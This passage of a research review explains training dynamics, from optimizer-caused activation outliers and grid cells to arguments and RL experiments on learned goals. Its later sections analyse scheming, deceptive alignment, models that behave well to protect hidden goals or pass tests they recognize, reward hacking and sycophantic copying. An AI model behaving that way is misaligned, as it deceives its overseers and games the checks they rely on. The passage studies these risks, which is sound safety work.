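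In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why these outliers lie on single coordinates when they could be spread over many, rather than what the outliers are for. Their measure was kurtosis, the average fourth power of the values' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their average squared deviation. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution, and features that point in random directions should give about that value. If 1,279 coordinates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and one more coordinate has the value 20, the kurtosis is about 74.

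Their model had 200 million weights and 1,280 coordinates, and a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with outliers. They tested three possible causes:

| Possible cause | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The normalization step treats each coordinate separately | Replaced it with one that treats all directions alike | Same loss, and outliers at least as strong |
| Rounding errors when the model runs | Rotated the trained model | Almost no change in the loss |
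| Rounding errors during training | Trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers | Same loss, and a kurtosis of about 3 in the stream |

The models with random rotations performed as well as the ordinary one, so good performance does not require alignment with the coordinates. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the alignment to Adam. Adam rescales the step for each weight, which made it the strongest remaining operation that treats coordinates separately. They did not test this explanation by changing the optimizer.

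Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-weight model on children's stories twice. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose to over 100. With gradient descent with momentum, which isn't tied to any coordinates, it stayed near zero, though this run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Adam turned out not to be the only cause. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained versions of GPT-2 with 130 million weights and also designed OrthoAdam, which applies Adam's rescaling in randomly rotated coordinates. Here "modified" attention can attend to nothing at all, and "shared" normalization has one learned scale for all coordinates:

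| Optimizer | Attention | Normalization | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Modified | Shared | 140 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | Modified | Shared | 5 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | Shared | 3 |
| OrthoAdam | Ordinary | Shared | 323 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | One scale per coordinate | 381 |

The first and third rows isolate Adam's effect. The two models predict text about equally well, but only one has outliers. The last two rows show that a different optimizer doesn't prevent outliers if other parts of the design promote them. Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimizers the "primary contributor" in their abstract, which is fair only for models that already have the other two changes.

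Results from larger models are consistent with this. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined a different optimizer, Muon, with a single normalization scale and an extra matrix after the embedding. They trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens. Its excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) notes that Muon alone doesn't remove enough of the outliers.

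### What the outliers do

A structure that an optimizer causes may still be useful. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that outliers control the size of the other activations. Before most operations, a transformer divides each list of activations by its root mean square. If 1,280 coordinates have a typical size of 1 and one of them rises to 100, the division shrinks the others to about a third of their former size. The model can then nearly remove the outlier itself by multiplying its coordinate by a small learned weight. In one model, this weight was as low as 0.004, while most others stayed near 1.

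They tested this in models with 2 billion weights, still trained with ordinary recipes using Adam. Training broke down when they capped activations at 100, but a cap of 1,000 only raised the final loss from 1.964 to 1.970. *A Unified View* concludes that outliers are not mere artifacts, while *S2D* (2026), which presents a method for reducing them, describes their extreme size as mostly an artifact of optimization.

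Another experiment by Qiu and colleagues is more informative about the outliers' origin because it removed the need for them. A small gate after each normalization let the model rescale its activations directly. The largest activation was 430, compared with 2,800 in a model that had gates only in its attention, and the loss was slightly lower, at 1.951 instead of 1.957. As in the example of the island without parasites, the need was removed, and training produced much smaller outliers. This is good evidence that usefulness contributes to their size, although a gate also changes the gradients in other ways.

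The two accounts mostly explain different properties, so they conflict less than they seem to. Rotating a list of activations doesn't change its root mean square, so a large value along any direction would shrink the others equally well. The need for rescaling can therefore explain why a value in the stream grows large, but not why it lies on a single coordinate. Adam can explain the alignment, and so can a separate normalization scale for each coordinate, which makes a large value easier to suppress afterwards if it lies on one coordinate.

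### Do grid cells come from the task?

Grid cells are neurons in the mammalian brain that fire when the animal is at certain places, which form a hexagonal lattice. Neuroscientists suspect that these cells help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Several groups trained recurrent networks, which update an internal state at every step, on path integration and found units with hexagonal patterns. This seemed to explain that brains have grid cells because systems develop them when they have to solve this task.

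Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, disputed this by keeping the task and varying the rest of the design. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), they analyzed more than 11,000 networks. Nearly 90% learned path integration, but only about 10% developed grid-like activity. They traced this activity to the training targets. Many of these networks learn to predict the activity of simulated place cells instead of a position. Each place cell responds most strongly at one location, and the researchers training the network choose the shape of that response.

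*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) defended the networks with a theory of when hexagons appear. If each simulated place cell has an active center and an inhibited ring around it, waves of one particular wavelength grow fastest during training. These waves can run in any direction, and many combinations of directions work equally well if units can have negative activity. If activity can't be negative, sets of three waves whose directions cancel out have an advantage. Because the waves have the same wavelength, their directions must be 120° apart to cancel out, and three such waves add up to a hexagonal lattice.

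This theory is a dynamical explanation with stated conditions. A low success rate across many designs doesn't refute it, because the rate depends on how many designs meet those conditions. But much of the original objection still holds, since the conditions concern the targets and the units, and path integration alone doesn't supply them.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues repeated in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) that networks almost never learn grid-like activity unless researchers insert it by means unrelated to path integration. A workshop paper, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), concluded that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in the networks.

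A later review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), reports that objectives rewarding only a good representation of position already produce hexagonal cells, but their lattices point in different directions. Adding path integration aligns them, as in the brain. So path integration seems to explain the shared orientation of grid cells in these models, but not the hexagonal pattern that made them look so convincing.

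### A useful function that training rarely finds

All these experiments start with a structure that exists. Trained networks can also lack a useful structure that their architecture allows, which shows that usefulness isn't enough to produce one. An example is parity, the task of saying whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed a transformer that does this correctly for lists of any length, so the architecture allows it. But trained transformers struggle with parity on long lists, and those that learn it for short lists usually fail on longer ones.

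Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this by how sensitive the answer is to the input. The sensitivity of a function is the number of positions at which changing one bit would change the answer, averaged over all inputs. For lists of 21 bits, the sensitivities are:

| Task | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Report the first bit | 1 |
| Report whether most bits are ones | 3.7 |
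| Report parity | 21 |

"Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?" proves that transformers that compute very sensitive functions of long inputs sit at isolated points among the possible weights, where a slight change to the weights makes the answer wrong. Training is therefore unlikely to reach such points or stay there. In the paper's experiments, the loss around networks trained on parity became steeper as the inputs grew longer, while the steepness hardly changed for networks trained on the majority task.

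Another, simpler obstacle is that a structure can be useful globally but not locally. A circuit that tracks all 21 bits would cut the loss from 0.69, the value for guessing, to zero. But a circuit that tracks 20 of them is right exactly half the time, because the missing bit reverses the answer in half of all cases. So on the full set of lists, a partial solution gives no advantage that gradient descent could build on.

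Parity becomes much easier if the model can write down the running answer after each bit. Each step then depends on only two bits, the previous answer and the next input, so its sensitivity is low. The final answer is as useful as before, but training now rewards the steps that lead to it.

### A ladder of evidence

Saphra sorts evidence into observations, correlations and experiments, and each kind can come from finished models or from training. For claims about why a structure formed, we can arrange the evidence from training roughly by how many rival explanations it excludes:

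| Evidence | Example | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across checkpoints | BERT's grammar score jumps just after its attention pattern appears | Something else may have caused both |
| Changed data | The months still form a circle without their co-occurrences | Other data may carry the same information |
| Changed initialization or optimizer | Outliers are large with Adam and almost absent with OrthoAdam | The effect may depend on the rest of the design |
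| Suppression during training | BERT learns less grammar without the attention pattern | The penalty may block other things too |
| Prediction before training | The theory of early gradients predicts the features for XOR | Another theory may make the same prediction |

A prediction made in advance ranks highest because nobody can adjust it to fit the result. It is most convincing when rival theories predict something else, which they did not for XOR. The other kinds of evidence have no strict order. A clean comparison of optimizers can be better evidence than a blunt penalty, and one kind of evidence can't always replace another.

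Suppressing a structure shows what it contributes to later learning. To test whether usefulness produced the structure, researchers should change how useful it is without directly altering the structure. Adding gates did this for outliers. For BERT, researchers could supply each word's grammatical neighbors through a separate input, so that attention heads no longer had to find them. If the specialized heads then failed to form, they probably form in ordinary training because they supply this information. If they formed anyway, something else would have to explain them, such as the tendency of related words to appear close together.

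## Arguments about learned goals and the premises they need

Researchers who warn that training could give an AI system an unintended goal often start from the premise that a system with that goal would score well. This is a functional premise, like the fact that Fourier features can add numbers, so it doesn't show that training will produce the goal. A good test of each argument is to grant all its functional premises and see what still needs to be shown.

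Most of the arguments concern reinforcement learning (RL). A model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an update makes attempts with above-average scores more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests on code. The score, called the reward, usually depends on what the model did rather than what it was trying to achieve.

### A goal that would score well

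*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) considers networks that learn to search. Such a network compares possible actions and picks the one that scores best on an objective represented inside it. That objective can differ from the training objective without affecting behavior in training. If the exit is the only green thing in every training maze, a network whose objective is to reach green things scores as well as one whose objective is to reach the exit.

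The most worrying case is a system that knows it is in training and behaves well so that training won't change its objective. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, studies a version of this called scheming, in which a model earns reward as a means to gain power later. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to do it. The argument from fitness goes like this:

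1. A system with almost any long-term goal can earn high reward by doing what its graders want. (Functional)
2. Earning reward serves that goal, because otherwise training might change the goal or developers might not deploy the system. (Functional)
3. No other kind of system does better on the training objective, including any penalty on its weights. (Optimality)
4. Updates from the actual starting weights lead to such a system. (Dynamical)

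Even if the functional premises are true, they show only that a schemer could earn high reward. It might still do worse on the full objective, for instance because its extra reasoning takes up capacity. And if it does as well as any other system, a system that simply wants to do the task may do equally well. The objective doesn't favor one equally good system over another, just as it didn't favor one relabeled set of frequencies over another in modular addition.

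Hubinger and colleagues recognized that training must be able to reach a learned search procedure through small local improvements. They also gave a reason why varied tasks might favor one. Suppose that training has a total optimization power P to spend on N tasks. It can tune the network for each task separately, or spend f(x) on a search procedure that contributes x to every task. The average result per task is then

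(P − f(x))/N + x.

If P = 100 and f(x) = x², the best value of x is 0.5 for one task and 5 for ten tasks. The search procedure has to be built only once, so building it is more worthwhile when it can be used on more tasks. But this argument only shows which allocation is optimal. Gradient descent doesn't work out the allocation in advance, so we still need to know whether a partly built search procedure is any better than none.

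### Counting goals

Carlsmith also sets out an argument that training will probably produce a schemer because there are so many possible schemers:

1. Systems that don't scheme need fairly specific goals to earn high reward. (Functional)
2. Schemers can earn high reward with a very wide range of goals. (Functional)
3. There are therefore more high-reward schemers than other high-reward systems. (Follows from the two functional premises)
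4. Other things being equal, training is more likely to produce a kind of system if there are more systems of that kind. (Dynamical)

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. There are far more ways to be wrong on new data than to be right, yet trained networks often generalize.

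Modular addition shows how badly such a count can predict what a network learns. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on a modular addition table with 8,938 pairs left out. Each pair has 113 possible answers, so there are 113^8,938 ways to complete the table, or about 10^18,350. The network learned the only one that matches modular addition.

Hubinger replied that we should count settings of the weights instead of functions, because many settings can implement the same function, and simple functions tend to have more of them. This answers the overfitting objection, but it makes the argument depend on two further claims that don't follow from the number of possible long-term goals. Schemers would have to occupy more of the weight space than other high-reward systems, and training would have to find systems roughly in proportion to the space they occupy.

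Carlsmith himself relies more on a looser version of the argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a reason to think training avoids it. Belrose and Pope reject this version too. The looser argument seems reasonable as advice about uncertainty, but it doesn't describe a mechanism, so we can't use it to judge whether the probability is 1% or 50%.

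Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a separate slot for a goal that training could fill with any of countless possible goals. If a network's "goal" is just a summary of many learned habits, we learn little by counting the sentences that could describe a goal. A defender of the counting argument can restate it in terms of behavior, but then has to count whole patterns of behavior, and it's no longer obvious that most of them involve scheming.

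### Simple goals and fast reasoning

A claim that scheming goals are simple is different from a claim that they are numerous. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, compares three systems that behave equally well in training. One has its developers' aims built into it. Another has a goal that refers to whatever its developers want. The third has some other long-term goal and behaves well in order to protect it. The developers' aims may be complicated, and a goal that refers to them has to refer to exactly the right thing, but a deceptive system can use whatever long-term goal is simplest. The argument can be written as follows:

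1. A deceptive system can earn high reward with a very simple goal. (Functional)
2. This makes the whole system simpler than its rivals, so it scores better when the objective rewards simplicity. (Optimality)
3. Training ends at or near the simplest system that earns high reward. (Dynamical)

A goal that is easy to state can be complex to implement. An argument about goals would therefore have to compare whole systems, as theorists did with memorizing and Fourier networks, and include whatever each system uses to connect its goal to its actions.

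Any saving may also be small. A capable model already has concepts for many things it could pursue, and picking out one of a million concepts takes only 20 bits. For reasons like this, Carlsmith doubts that simpler goals give schemers much of an advantage.

Speed may favor a system other than a schemer, because a schemer has to take into account that earning reward will help it get what it wants later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a system that directly wants reward, or something else close to being selected, can skip this step. But the post also stresses that such systems are far from certain to arise. Simplicity and speed could therefore favor different goals, and anyone who relies on either has to show how strongly the actual training process selects for it.

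### When the path decides

Hubinger distinguishes two ways in which training could work. If path dependence is low, runs with the same data and objective end up with similar systems, so we can concentrate on which final system is simplest. If it is high, the order in which a model learns things matters. He argues that deception is likely in both cases. His argument for high path dependence is roughly this:

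1. Early in training, the model acquires rough substitutes for the intended goal. (Dynamical)
2. It comes to understand its training before updates have corrected these substitutes. (Dynamical)
3. If one of them is a long-term goal, the model can protect it by earning high reward. (Functional)
4. Once the model does this, updates have little reason to change the goal any further. (Dynamical)

This argument depends mostly on the order of events in training and very little on the functional premise. Someone could test the order by examining copies of the model saved throughout training. If a model learns what its developers want before it has any long-term goals, the argument fails. The last premise is also doubtful, because other updates or weight decay could still change a goal that has no effect on reward. The model could also get so used to pursuing reward that it loses its original reason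 for doing so.

A small mathematical model shows how the path can matter. Suppose that a model acts on one of several motives, where motive i has a share wᵢ of the attempts and earns an average reward rᵢ. The share is proportional to e^(ηᵢ), and gradient ascent on the average reward r̄ changes ηᵢ at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) proves that motives that earn less than the highest reward eventually disappear. If two motives tie for the highest reward, the more common one becomes increasingly common relative to the other, because it gets a larger update each time.

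Geodesic, a research group, applies the same equation to aligned and misaligned motives that lead to identical behavior in training. For example, suppose that both earn a reward of 1, and that an ineffective way of thinking earns 0:

| Stage | Aligned | Misaligned | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6% | 4% | 90% |
| Later | 48% | 18% | 34% |
| Later still | 89% | 9% | 2% |

If the misaligned motive starts at 6% and the aligned one at 4%, the misaligned motive ends up at 89%. The reward curve is identical in both runs, so nobody could use it to tell them apart.

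When the rewards differ, the starting shares mainly affect how long the motive with the higher reward takes to take over. Geodesic considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but can use a hack that always works. If nearly all attempts are honest at first and 0.1% use the hack, the hack takes over after about 2,500 units of time, according to the equation. If only 0.01% use it, this takes about 25,000 units. The hack is optimal in both cases, but training may stop before it takes over. In simulations that sample a limited number of attempts, some runs also find the hack early by luck.

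So the degree of path dependence can vary within a single training process. In this model, it is high among motives that earn the same reward and disappears, given enough time, among motives that earn different rewards. Real networks can be more complicated, because the order of the tasks may change what a model learns to pursue. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies this in over 100 training pipelines, using more than 250 environments that differ from the training ones.

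The equation also resembles what happens in at least some language model training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each update in GRPO, a common RL algorithm, changes a behavior's log-weight in proportion to the behavior's frequency times its average advantage. The report's predictions of changes in behavior were more accurate when they used both how common a behavior was before RL and how much the reward favored it.

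### Reward as a cause of learning

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, attacks the step from "this system would get the most reward" to "this system will want reward". In his view, reward is something that shapes a model's thinking, and the model need not represent it at all. Imagine a robot that gets reward for putting trash in a bin. If it reaches for trash because it has recognized trash, the update strengthens that response. It doesn't install a wish for the number that the grader writes down. His argument has these steps:

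1. In common RL methods, reward strengthens the computations that contributed to the rewarded action. (Dynamical)
2. It can't strengthen a computation that never affected an action. (Dynamical)
3. Early in training, the computations that earn reward are mostly about the task and not about reward. (Dynamical)
4. So a model can learn to earn high reward without coming to want it, even if a model that wanted reward would earn more. (Conclusion)

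Turner can accept every functional premise of the fitness argument, because his objection is that they concern the wrong stage. His objection applies the distinction between global and local usefulness to goals. An RL model's influence on its own training data also supports his argument, because a model that never tries some way of getting reward never receives the update that would reinforce it.

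The best reply is that the premise about early training may not hold for modern language models. They are trained on text about graders, tests and RL before their own RL begins, so they may occasionally think about how an attempt will be scored. If such thoughts raise reward, updates can make them more frequent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) hypothesizes that this becomes more likely as RL scales up, because paying attention to the grader works under almost any reward function.

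Another reply is that a system that learns to predict reward and uses the prediction to choose between plans has predicted reward as its target by design. Turner's argument is strongest for methods that directly reinforce actions. Neither reply shows that a model will come to seek reward, but together they show that his conclusion doesn't hold in general. To predict that a particular model won't seek reward, we would need to know how often its reasoning already involves reward and whether that reasoning improves its score.

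### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) combine many of these ideas in their behavioral selection model. They treat an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behavior that causes training to strengthen it. They use a causal graph to predict which patterns will gain influence. The graph runs from the AI's actions, through reward, to influence in deployment.

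Consider a coding model whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from another model. A motive to write correct code does well, but not as well as possible if some tests are wrong, because passing those tests requires incorrect code. Three kinds of motive can earn the maximum:

| Motive | Why it leads to maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Wanting reward, or something else close to being selected | The model directly pursues what training reinforces |
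| Wanting something that requires influence later | The model pursues reward as a means |
| A suitable mixture of narrower motives | Each one earns reward in the situations where it applies |

Selection by reward alone doesn't determine which of these motives a model learns. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore add implicit priors, their term for everything else that makes a motive more or less likely. These include habits from pretraining (the earlier stage in which a language model learns from text), simplicity, speed and the number of possible long-term goals. They compare the result to Bayesian inference, in which a hypothesis that fits the evidence perfectly can still be unlikely if its prior is low.

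This is a useful way to organize the arguments, but it leaves much of what we'd want to know to the priors. Even if all three kinds of motive earn the maximum, we would still have to measure how common each is at the start and how fast each grows. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their model would help little if motives formed in a very path-dependent way. For instance, early penalties might stop an AI from trying a certain hack, so it never discovers a subtler version that would have worked.

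They also point out that reward isn't the only way models are selected. Developers test models before deploying them, and they can offer a model high reward for something harmful. A strict reward-seeker would accept and reveal itself, while a schemer that recognizes the test may pass. A motive ideal for earning reward may therefore do badly once developers respond to such tests.

The model suggests why a general motive might beat a mixture of narrow ones. In an unfamiliar training task, a network may have no suitable habit yet but may still be able to work out what the grader will reward. Updates then strengthen the general motive to satisfy the grader, which the network can also use in the next unfamiliar task. Whether this happens often enough for the general motive to prevail depends on how varied the training is.

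### When variety favors reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, turns this idea into equations. It sorts each attempt into one of two groups, depending on whether the model reasons about reward. On any one environment (a type of training task with its own grading), let p be the probability of reward-seeking. Let s be the average reward when the model does it, and l the average reward when it relies on local skill instead. The expected reward is then

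R = ps + (1 − p)l.

Each of the three quantities lies between 0 and 1 and follows an S-shaped curve as training changes an underlying variable. With z for the log-odds of p, x for those of s and y for those of l, a reconstruction of the rules from the post's description is

dz/dt = G₁ p(1 − p)(s − l)

dx/dt = G₂ p s(1 − s)

dy/dt = G₃ (1 − p) l(1 − l).

Reward-seeking becomes more common when it earns more reward than local skill does. Each skill improves faster when the model uses it more. The constants G set the speed of improvement, and they grow with the number of environments N if lessons carry over between environments. If all environments are alike and a fraction c of each lesson carries over, the speed is multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)c.

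For a worked case, suppose that reward-seeking attempts earn 0.8 and that local skill starts at 0.2. Reasoning about reward carries over completely between environments, so G₁ = N, while local skill doesn't carry over at all, so G₃ = 1. To keep the calculation short, hold s at 0.8 until local skill has caught up. Dividing the rate of change of p by that of l gives

dp/dl = N p²(1 − p)(0.8 − l) / (l²(1 − l)²).

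While p is small, this means that 1/p falls by about 3.9N as l rises from 0.2 to 0.8. If reward-seeking starts at 1%, then 1/p starts at 100, so it takes about 26 environments for reward-seeking to become common in time. If it starts at 0.1%, it takes about 257. The solution gives these rates of reward-seeking at the moment when local skill catches up:

| Environments | Starting rate 1% | Starting rate 0.1% |
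|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 0.10% |
| 25 | 19% | 0.11% |
| 30 | Almost 100% | 0.11% |
| 250 | Almost 100% | 4% |
| 300 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

With too few environments, local skill overtakes reward-seeking and p starts to fall. With enough, most attempts soon involve reward-seeking, so the model gets better at it and hardly practices its local skills. The transition is sharp because p grows at a rate proportional to p², the same kind of feedback that makes one frequency dominate in a neuron.

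A starting rate ten times lower thus requires about ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL* finds a similar relationship, which is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. The relationship holds in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differ in their starting skills, learning speeds and similarity to each other.

The result depends on reasoning about reward carrying over between environments better than local skill does. If both carried over equally well, they would speed up equally, and in the worked case extra environments would not change which one wins. The simulations likewise assume that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as local skill. These premises are about training dynamics, and varied training alone doesn't guarantee them.

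Several other assumptions are unrealistic, as the post acknowledges. Real attempts don't divide neatly into two groups, and getting better at a task would probably help a reward-seeking model too. One reader objected that the post's model leaves out how hard a skill is to learn. If reward-seeking depends on the same local skills, a network might perform better if training improved those skills without adding reasoning about reward.

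Another comment on the post objects that arithmetic also carries over between many tasks, and it isn't reward-seeking. The equations don't represent reward as something the model thinks about, so s could just as well be the skill of working out what a user wants. Varied training would then favor that motive if it starts out common enough and earns more reward than local habits. To predict whether training favors reward-seeking in particular, we have to measure how much reward it earns compared with other general motives, including the intended one.

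*Physics of RL* proposes doing this in small, controlled experiments. Researchers would give a language model a known starting rate of reward-seeking, choose environments where reward-seeking helps, and measure how well each skill transfers. They could then check whether training on more environments compensates for a lower starting rate. Since then, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has introduced a general framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more common.

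It can be hard to know which motive an update strengthens, even with good measurements of behavior. In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that gaming the grader is acceptable, hoping it will learn to do so only as a way of following instructions. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, points out that training might instead strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to other features of the training environments. Both outcomes could earn the same reward in training, so developers would have to test the model on tasks where following instructions and seeking reward lead to different actions.

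## What reinforcement learning experiments show about learned motives

Different motives can earn the same reward, so researchers need evidence beyond the reward curve to tell which one a model has learned. They have begun to measure which traits spread during RL, and how models act when they believe their grader rewards something other than what their developers want.

### Reinforcing what the model already does

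RL trains a model on outputs it produces. For example, *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code* describes how Olmo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned to program with rewards that came from running its programs on test cases. In GRPO, the algorithm that Olmo's developers adapted, the model makes several attempts at each problem. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A behavior that appears in none of the attempts has no advantage, so training can't reinforce it directly.

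For a model that stores a separate log-weight for every possible answer to a prompt, this is exact. GRPO changes the log-weight of an answer c in proportion to

Σ Aᵢ(1ᵢ − π(c)),

where the sum runs over the attempts, Aᵢ is an attempt's advantage, 1ᵢ is 1 if that attempt was c and 0 if it wasn't, and π(c) is the current probability of c. If no attempt was c, the sum is −π(c) Σ Aᵢ. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the log-weight of c doesn't move. In a neural network, answers share weights, and reinforcing one answer can make similar answers more likely even if the model has never produced them. But the process still starts from what the model tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies the same point to motives: exploration determines which of them the reward function ever gets to evaluate.

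### The Price equation

A trait that earns no reward can still spread during RL if it tends to occur in attempts that do well for other reasons. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with an equation that George Price published in 1970 for changes in gene frequency under natural selection.

Suppose that an update changes the probability of output a from p(a) to p′(a), and write ω(a) for the ratio p′(a)/p(a). Each output has a trait score s(a), for example 1 if it mentions the grader and 0 if it doesn't. The update may also change the score itself, to s′(a) = s(a) + Δs(a). Let E stand for the average over outputs before the update. If every output that is possible afterwards was already possible before, the average of ω is

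E[ω] = Σ p(a) · p′(a)/p(a) = Σ p′(a) = 1.

The average trait score is E[s] before the update and Σ p′(a)s′(a) = E[ωs′] after it. The change is therefore

ΔT = E[ωs′] − E[s]

= (E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s]) + E[ωΔs]

= Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs].

The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive if outputs with the trait gain probability on average. The other term, transmission, is the change in the trait score of the outputs themselves.

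For example, suppose that a model answers one prompt ten times. Two answers mention the grader, and both earn a reward of 1. Of the other eight, four earn 1 and four earn 0. If the update simply weights each answer by its reward, ω is the reward divided by the average reward of 0.6:

| Answers | Number | ω | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the grader, reward 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 20% | 33% |
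| Don't mention it, reward 1 | 4 | 1.67 | 40% | 67% |
| Don't mention it, reward 0 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% |

Selection raises the trait's share by 0.2 × 1.67 − 0.2 = 0.13, from 20% to 33%. Real updates are much smaller. If one update makes each rewarded answer 4% more likely and each unrewarded answer 6% less likely, the trait's share rises only to 20.8%, and further updates like it move the share toward 33%.

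Mentioning the grader may not have helped the model earn the reward. Perhaps the model mentions the grader when it works carefully, and the care produced the right answers. The numbers would be the same in either case. To tell the difference, researchers could stop the model from mentioning the grader and see whether its reward falls. If the reward stays the same, the mentions became more common only because they occurred alongside successful answers.

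This works under GRPO only if the ten answers come from the same prompt. If the model mentioned the grader only on easy problems it always solves, every attempt at one of those problems would earn the same reward, so all the advantages would be zero and the trait wouldn't spread this way.

Transmission is zero for any trait determined by the text alone, because updating the model doesn't change whether a given answer mentions the grader, for example. It can be nonzero for internal traits. Suppose s is the strength of some direction in the activations while the model processes an answer, again 1 for two of the answers and 0 for the rest. If the update raises s by 0.1 for every answer, transmission adds 0.1 to the 0.13 from selection. In principle, transmission alone could change a model's motives without changing what it writes.

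The equation is an identity, so it holds for any training run. We calculate ω by comparing the model before and after the update, so ω already includes the effect of whatever caused the change. Soubki and colleagues therefore present the equation as a way to account for changes after they happen, rather than to forecast them. Forecasting requires a rule for ω. Weighting by reward is one such rule, but it holds only roughly in a neural network.

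Soubki and colleagues' opening example shows how easy it is to mix up correlation and cause. They present the male long-tailed widowbird's tail, which is about half a metre long, as a trait that goes along with fitness without causing it. But in the experiment they cite, Andersson glued extra feathers to some males' tails, and those males had more mating success, so a long tail does seem to help a male reproduce. Their fox example is a better illustration of a hitchhiking trait. From 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

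### Hitchhikers in language models

Soubki and colleagues first simulated a model choosing among 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts. A hidden quality determined how likely an answer was to earn reward, and the researchers gave answers a trait that correlated with this quality but did not itself affect the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The trait was a hitchhiker by design, so its frequency changed because of its correlation with quality and not because it earned reward itself.

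The main experiment trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the training condition. To measure the suggestion's effect, the experiment tested each trained model on 512 questions, asking each question in two separate prompts with different wrong suggestions. It then compared how often the model chose a given wrong answer when the prompt suggested that answer and when it suggested the other one.

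| Suggestions right in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| None given | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The sum of the selection terms over training was within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition. Since the equation is an identity, this mainly confirms that a few samples per question are enough to estimate the terms.

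With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, so copying a suggestion increases reward only if suggestions are right more often than that. In the table, copying appeared in exactly those conditions. For a model that can't yet do the arithmetic, copying a suggestion that is right 75% of the time earns three times the reward of guessing. Copying therefore helps cause success, unlike the floppy ears, which only accompanied it. Soubki and colleagues call both kinds of trait hitchhikers, because they apply the term to any trait the reward function doesn't explicitly target.

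Copying was not the best strategy either. Correct arithmetic would have received more reward than copying in every condition, and the models without suggestions learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly in the same 100 updates. Some runs ended up copying because it was useful early, while other runs with equally reliable suggestions did not. These results are good evidence about what caused the copying, but they provide little evidence about motives. Soubki and colleagues call the behavior sycophancy, but a model this small may copy an answer from its prompt without representing the user's wishes at all.

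They also tracked internal features while a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, learned to solve word problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features of which only a few are active at once, to get 32,768 features from the model's layer 12. They followed 15: five whose activity correlated positively with reward at the start, five with a negative correlation and five with almost none. The positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active, mostly within the first three to five updates, while the model's accuracy went on improving. The equation predicted the change at each update with a correlation of 0.98.

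Soubki and colleagues got this clean result by training only the layers after layer 12. The same text therefore always produced the same features, so transmission was zero. This is a sensible way to test the selection term, but it excludes the case that matters most for motives, in which training changes how the model processes a given text. They acknowledge that developers may not be able to freeze layers in practice, and that the direction representing a concept can rotate during training. A measure based on a fixed "misaligned" direction could then gradually stop tracking what it was meant to track.

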